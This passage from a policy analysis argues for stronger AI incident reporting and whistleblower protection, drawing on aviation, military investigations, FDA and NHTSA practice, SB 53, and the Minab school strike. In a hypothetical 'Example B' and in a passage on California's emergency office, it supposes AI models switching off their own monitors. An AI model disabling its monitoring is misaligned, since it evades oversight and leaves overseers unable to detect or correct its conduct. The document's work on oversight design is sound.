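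According to *New AI Incident Reporting Program Proposed for DOD* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Wiley, no federal program currently monitors AI incidents comprehensively. The firm also noticed a weakness in how the draft protects people who report, because it only bars the department from punishing them "on the basis of that report alone". Suppose the analyst's report led investigators to the time stamps, showing that the analyst had approved earlier lists in nine seconds each. The command could discipline the analyst on the basis of the time stamps, and colleagues would probably conclude that keeping quiet was safer.

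MeriTalk reported that the committee kept the program in the bill it approved in June. The full House passed its defense bill 216 to 212 on July 22, amid disputes unrelated to AI. Most Democrats opposed the bill because of the war in Iran. *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill* (Lee, 2026) reports that Senate Democrats had blocked the Senate's version a week earlier for the same reason, and that House leaders had tied their bill to a disputed voting law.

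The bill was still unfinished in the autumn. On October 22, the Center for American Progress's *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* urged lawmakers to add protections to it. In November, the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027* still cited it by its Senate bill number.

The Banks-Gillibrand bill, formally the Insider Threat Reporting and Security Guidance Act, became public in October and had made no reported progress by early December. In June, Representative Ronny Jackson had offered a weaker, related measure as an amendment to the House defense bill. *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Jackson, 2026) proposed guidance on insider threats that no contractor would have to follow and included no duty to report incidents.

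Other members of Congress have introduced separate bills. One from June would make developers of frontier models report dangerous capabilities, according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026). Another went to the House Armed Services Committee on August 31, according to FastDemocracy's *Defense AI Reliability and Reporting Act* (2026). Any bill that has not become law when this Congress ends in early January will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

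### Why pilots report their own mistakes

In autumn 1974, a United Airlines crew approaching Dulles airport near Washington misunderstood an ambiguous instruction, descended too early and narrowly missed a mountain. United warned its own pilots. About six weeks later, a TWA crew made the same mistake and hit the mountain, killing all 92 people on board.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) invited pilots to report close calls, but few wanted to confess to the agency that could suspend their licenses. In 1976 NASA, which had no power over pilots, took over collecting the reports, creating the Aviation Safety Reporting System.

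A pilot, air traffic controller or mechanic sends NASA a report with a detachable strip that carries their name. Analysts read the report and may phone with questions, then return the strip and keep no record of the name. If a report describes an urgent hazard, NASA alerts the FAA or whoever else can fix it. The other reports go, without names, into a database that anyone can search.

In return, the FAA cannot use a report against the person who filed it, and it waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the person reported it within ten days and meets certain other conditions. The protection does not cover crimes or accidents. NASA has received more than two million reports and says it has never revealed a reporter's identity.

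The FAA waives the penalty even when it learns of the violation from another source, which addresses the weakness that Wiley found in Section 1501. The Pentagon's program would also lack NASA's independence, because a defense official would run it. The reports could instead go to a national laboratory with cleared staff, which would have no power over an analyst's career.

Anonymity would be harder to provide than in aviation, because hundreds of thousands of people fly or maintain aircraft in the United States, but perhaps 30 analysts use the model in Example A. A report that mentions a school, a date and a night shift could identify its writer even without a name. The laboratory could combine several incidents before sharing the lesson, though this would cause some delay.

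Collecting many reports does not guarantee that anyone will act on them. In January 2025 an Army helicopter and a passenger jet collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing 67 people. The National Transportation Safety Board then examined flight data and voluntary safety reports, and counted 15,214 occasions in just over three years when a helicopter and an airliner had come fairly close to each other near the airport. In 85 of these, they were less than 1,500 feet apart horizontally and 200 feet vertically. The FAA had the data but had not moved the helicopter route. A reporting program for military AI would need someone to count the reports and someone with the authority to suspend a system.

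### Two investigations of the same crash

The US armed forces often investigate a serious aircraft accident twice. In the Air Force, a safety board investigates first, to help prevent another crash. It can promise witnesses that nobody will use their statements to discipline or sue them. The board's conclusions are privileged, so they normally stay within the military's safety organizations.

A separate accident board prepares a report for the public. It receives the physical evidence and flight data from the safety board but has to interview the witnesses again, this time without a promise of confidentiality. In its report on an Osprey aircraft that crashed off Japan in November 2023, killing eight, the accident board blamed a gearbox failure and the crew's decision to keep flying despite repeated warnings.

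The military defended its practice of keeping confidential safety-board statements out of public reports all the way to the Supreme Court. An Air Force captain was injured while ejecting from his plane and sued the companies that made the ejection equipment. The companies asked for the confidential statements, and the court ruled for the Air Force in *United States v. Weber Aircraft Corp.* (1984). The argument for secrecy is that a mechanic who may have forgotten to tighten a bolt will admit it to the safety board only if the admission cannot be used in court. But the family of someone killed in a crash may never see the admission that best explains it, because they can read only the public report.

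The same method could work for the model in Example A. A safety team could ask analysts how they really use the model and promise not to pass on their answers, while another team used the logs to establish who had approved what. But safety boards currently investigate mainly accidents. When a deliberate strike kills civilians, the military normally orders a command investigation, which offers witnesses no comparable promise.

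### When regulators know and the public does not

The Food and Drug Administration has a public database of injuries and malfunctions involving medical devices. Doctors and researchers search it for signs that a product is dangerous. From the late 1990s, the agency also let some manufacturers send periodic summaries of familiar problems to a database that outsiders could not see. It reasoned that thousands of near-identical reports would create work without adding information.

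In March 2019 the journalist Christina Jewett of Kaiser Health News revealed that at least 1.1 million incidents had gone into the FDA's hidden database since 2016. In 2016 the public database contained 84 reports of injuries or malfunctions involving surgical staplers, while the hidden one contained nearly 10,000. The public figures would have badly misled a surgeon who checked them before choosing a stapler. The FDA ended the program and released data on 5.7 million incidents. In 2021 it tightened its rules for staplers used inside the body.

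The FDA wrongly assumed that when it knew about a problem, everyone else who needed to know did too. Regulators could easily make a similar mistake with AI. California's emergency office might learn that several companies' models had switched off their monitors, treat this as a known issue, and leave the next company to discover it on its own.

In 2021 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) ordered car companies to report crashes involving automated driving systems or advanced driver assistance. It publishes the reports, but companies have kept some of the information from the public. They may ask NHTSA to withhold three items as confidential business information: the software version, whether the system was operating in conditions it was designed for, and the description of what happened.

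For years, Tesla asked for all three redactions in almost every report. A reader could learn that a Tesla had hit a parked truck at night but not which software it was running, so researchers could not tell whether an update had made the cars safer. NHTSA received the full reports and could still act. In December 2023, Tesla recalled about two million cars after the agency investigated its Autopilot software. But the redactions prevented outsiders from checking whether the agency was doing enough.

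Even the unredacted totals can be misleading. Tesla's cars automatically send crash data to the company, while some competitors learn of many crashes only when a customer complains. The company with better monitoring therefore reports more crashes. If California ever named AI companies in its yearly summary, the one that monitored its models most carefully could look like the most dangerous. A useful summary would state both how each company looks for incidents and how many it found.

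### Whistleblowers with security clearances

If the command in Example A ignored the analyst's report, the analyst could not give the list to a newspaper without risking prosecution. The law allows service members to take such concerns to an inspector general or a member of Congress and prohibits reprisals for doing so. Other laws similarly protect civilian staff and contractors.

Under a procedure that Congress created in 1998, intelligence employees take an "urgent concern" to an inspector general, who has 14 days to decide whether it seems credible. The head of the agency then has seven days to send it to the congressional intelligence committees. An urgent concern can be a serious deficiency in an intelligence activity, which could include a model that often misidentifies buildings. Differences of opinion about policy do not qualify, and managers might argue that a dispute over the acceptable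 error rate is a policy disagreement.

If the inspector general does not find the complaint credible, the employee may approach the committees directly but must first get instructions on how to do so securely. An agency can therefore delay a complaint by failing to give instructions. In February 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that a complaint about Tulsi Gabbard, then director of national intelligence, had been held up in this way since the previous year. A pending Senate bill would require inspectors general to provide the instructions within seven days, according to the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report to Accompany S. 4615, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*.

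Retaliation is also hard to reverse. Officials are not allowed to revoke a clearance as punishment for a lawful disclosure, but they can give another reason for revoking it. The employee can appeal within the government and, in some cases, to a panel of inspectors general. Even if the appeal eventually succeeds, an analyst whose job is almost entirely classified work may have gone a year or more without it.

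### Whistleblowers at AI companies

Employees of AI companies who speak out may risk losing a great deal of money, though they do not usually risk prison. In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI had asked departing staff to sign agreements not to criticize the company, under threat of losing equity they had already earned. OpenAI apologized and released former employees from the agreements.

SB 53 now protects some of these employees. They may warn the state attorney general, federal authorities or certain colleagues if they reasonably believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or that the company has violated SB 53. Large developers must provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and give anyone who uses it monthly updates on the company's response.

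SB 53's protection applies only to employees whose job includes assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. The engineer in Example B who noticed that the model had switched off its monitor might work on an ordinary product team and so not be covered. A contractor would not be covered either. California's general whistleblower law covers more workers, but mainly for reports of suspected lawbreaking, and using a model carelessly inside a company often breaks no law. Extending SB 53's protection to everyone who works with an advanced model would be a simple improvement, since lawmakers cannot predict who will notice a problem.

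The EU's AI Office opened an encrypted channel for anonymous reports in November 2025, and since August 2026 EU whistleblower protections have covered employees, contractors and former staff who report breaches of the AI Act. An engineer in San Francisco could use the channel but would probably not get European legal protection against being fired. The EU rules also leave national protections for classified information in place, so they would be of little use to someone in Example A.

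### The strike on a school in Minab

On February 28, 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, a missile hit a girls' primary school in Minab, in southeastern Iran. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026) reported that it killed about 120 children. 95.5 WSB's *A US missile killed Iranian schoolchildren four months ago* (2026) identified the missile as American and described the strike as the deadliest reported in the war.

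The published evidence does not establish why the missile hit a school. US officials cited in press reports blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. All three could be true, or an old database could explain the strike without any error by an AI system. Officials may also prefer to blame software or another office's data because doing so draws attention away from the people who approved the target.

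Palantir's Maven toolkit helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the war's first 24 hours, according to Newsweek. This makes it plausible that AI helped choose this target, but does not show that it did, or that its help was decisive. Outlook India reported in *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026) that Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault. Outsiders cannot test that statement while the military's evidence is secret. Dario Amodei has said he does not know what role Claude had, if any. Two inspectors general issued their classified report on Maven 18 days before the strike, but the public summary covers Maven's management and not its accuracy.

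The investigation's public progress has been slow. It began in March, and investigators interviewed service members involved in the strike. The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*, relaying CNN, reported that the military had put off a separate review of the intelligence. By June 19 the main investigation was in its final stages, according to KABC's *Pentagon Nears Completion of Investigation Into Deadly Iran School Strike* (2026). Lawmakers demanded the findings on July 13 (Stewart and Ali, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*, Reuters, 2026). Newsweek wrote that the Pentagon had still not released them as of November 26.

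In September, Press TV's *Pentagon probe finds ‘cascade of preventable failures’ behind US strike* (2026) cited officials involved in the investigation as saying that the United States had known within hours that it was responsible. Press TV belongs to the Iranian state, which was at war with the United States, so its account needs confirmation from another source. If this is true, doubt about whose missile it was did not cause the delay.

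More than nine months after Minab, the public has no account like the one the Pentagon released less than seven months after a comparable disaster. In October 2015, a US aircraft attacked a Doctors Without Borders hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, killing 42 people. The military's long, redacted investigation report described a chain of human and technical errors. For example, a targeting system directed the crew to an empty field, and they then chose the hospital because it resembled the building described to them.

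Congress may eventually get one through the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), which includes a review of how intelligence agencies use AI to support targeting. However, the director of national intelligence would conduct the review, so officials would be reviewing agencies they supervise, and it might not cover this strike.

The Minab strike also exposes a gap in Section 1501. The draft covers an AI system that "causes" unintended harm, operates outside its guardrails, performs badly or comes close to causing harm. After such a strike, nobody would know at first whether any of these applied. A command that blamed the intelligence could decide it had no AI incident to report, and the logs that might prove it wrong could disappear before anyone asked for them.

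NHTSA avoided the same problem by ordering companies to report any serious crash in which driver assistance was in use at any time in the 30 seconds before impact, whether or not the software was to blame. An equivalent military rule would require a report whenever a strike harms civilians and an AI system helped find, rank or describe the target. The command would have to preserve the model version, the source reports and the approval records on the first day, and investigators could argue about the cause later. Officials could then tell Congress within days whether AI had been involved, even if the details stayed classified.
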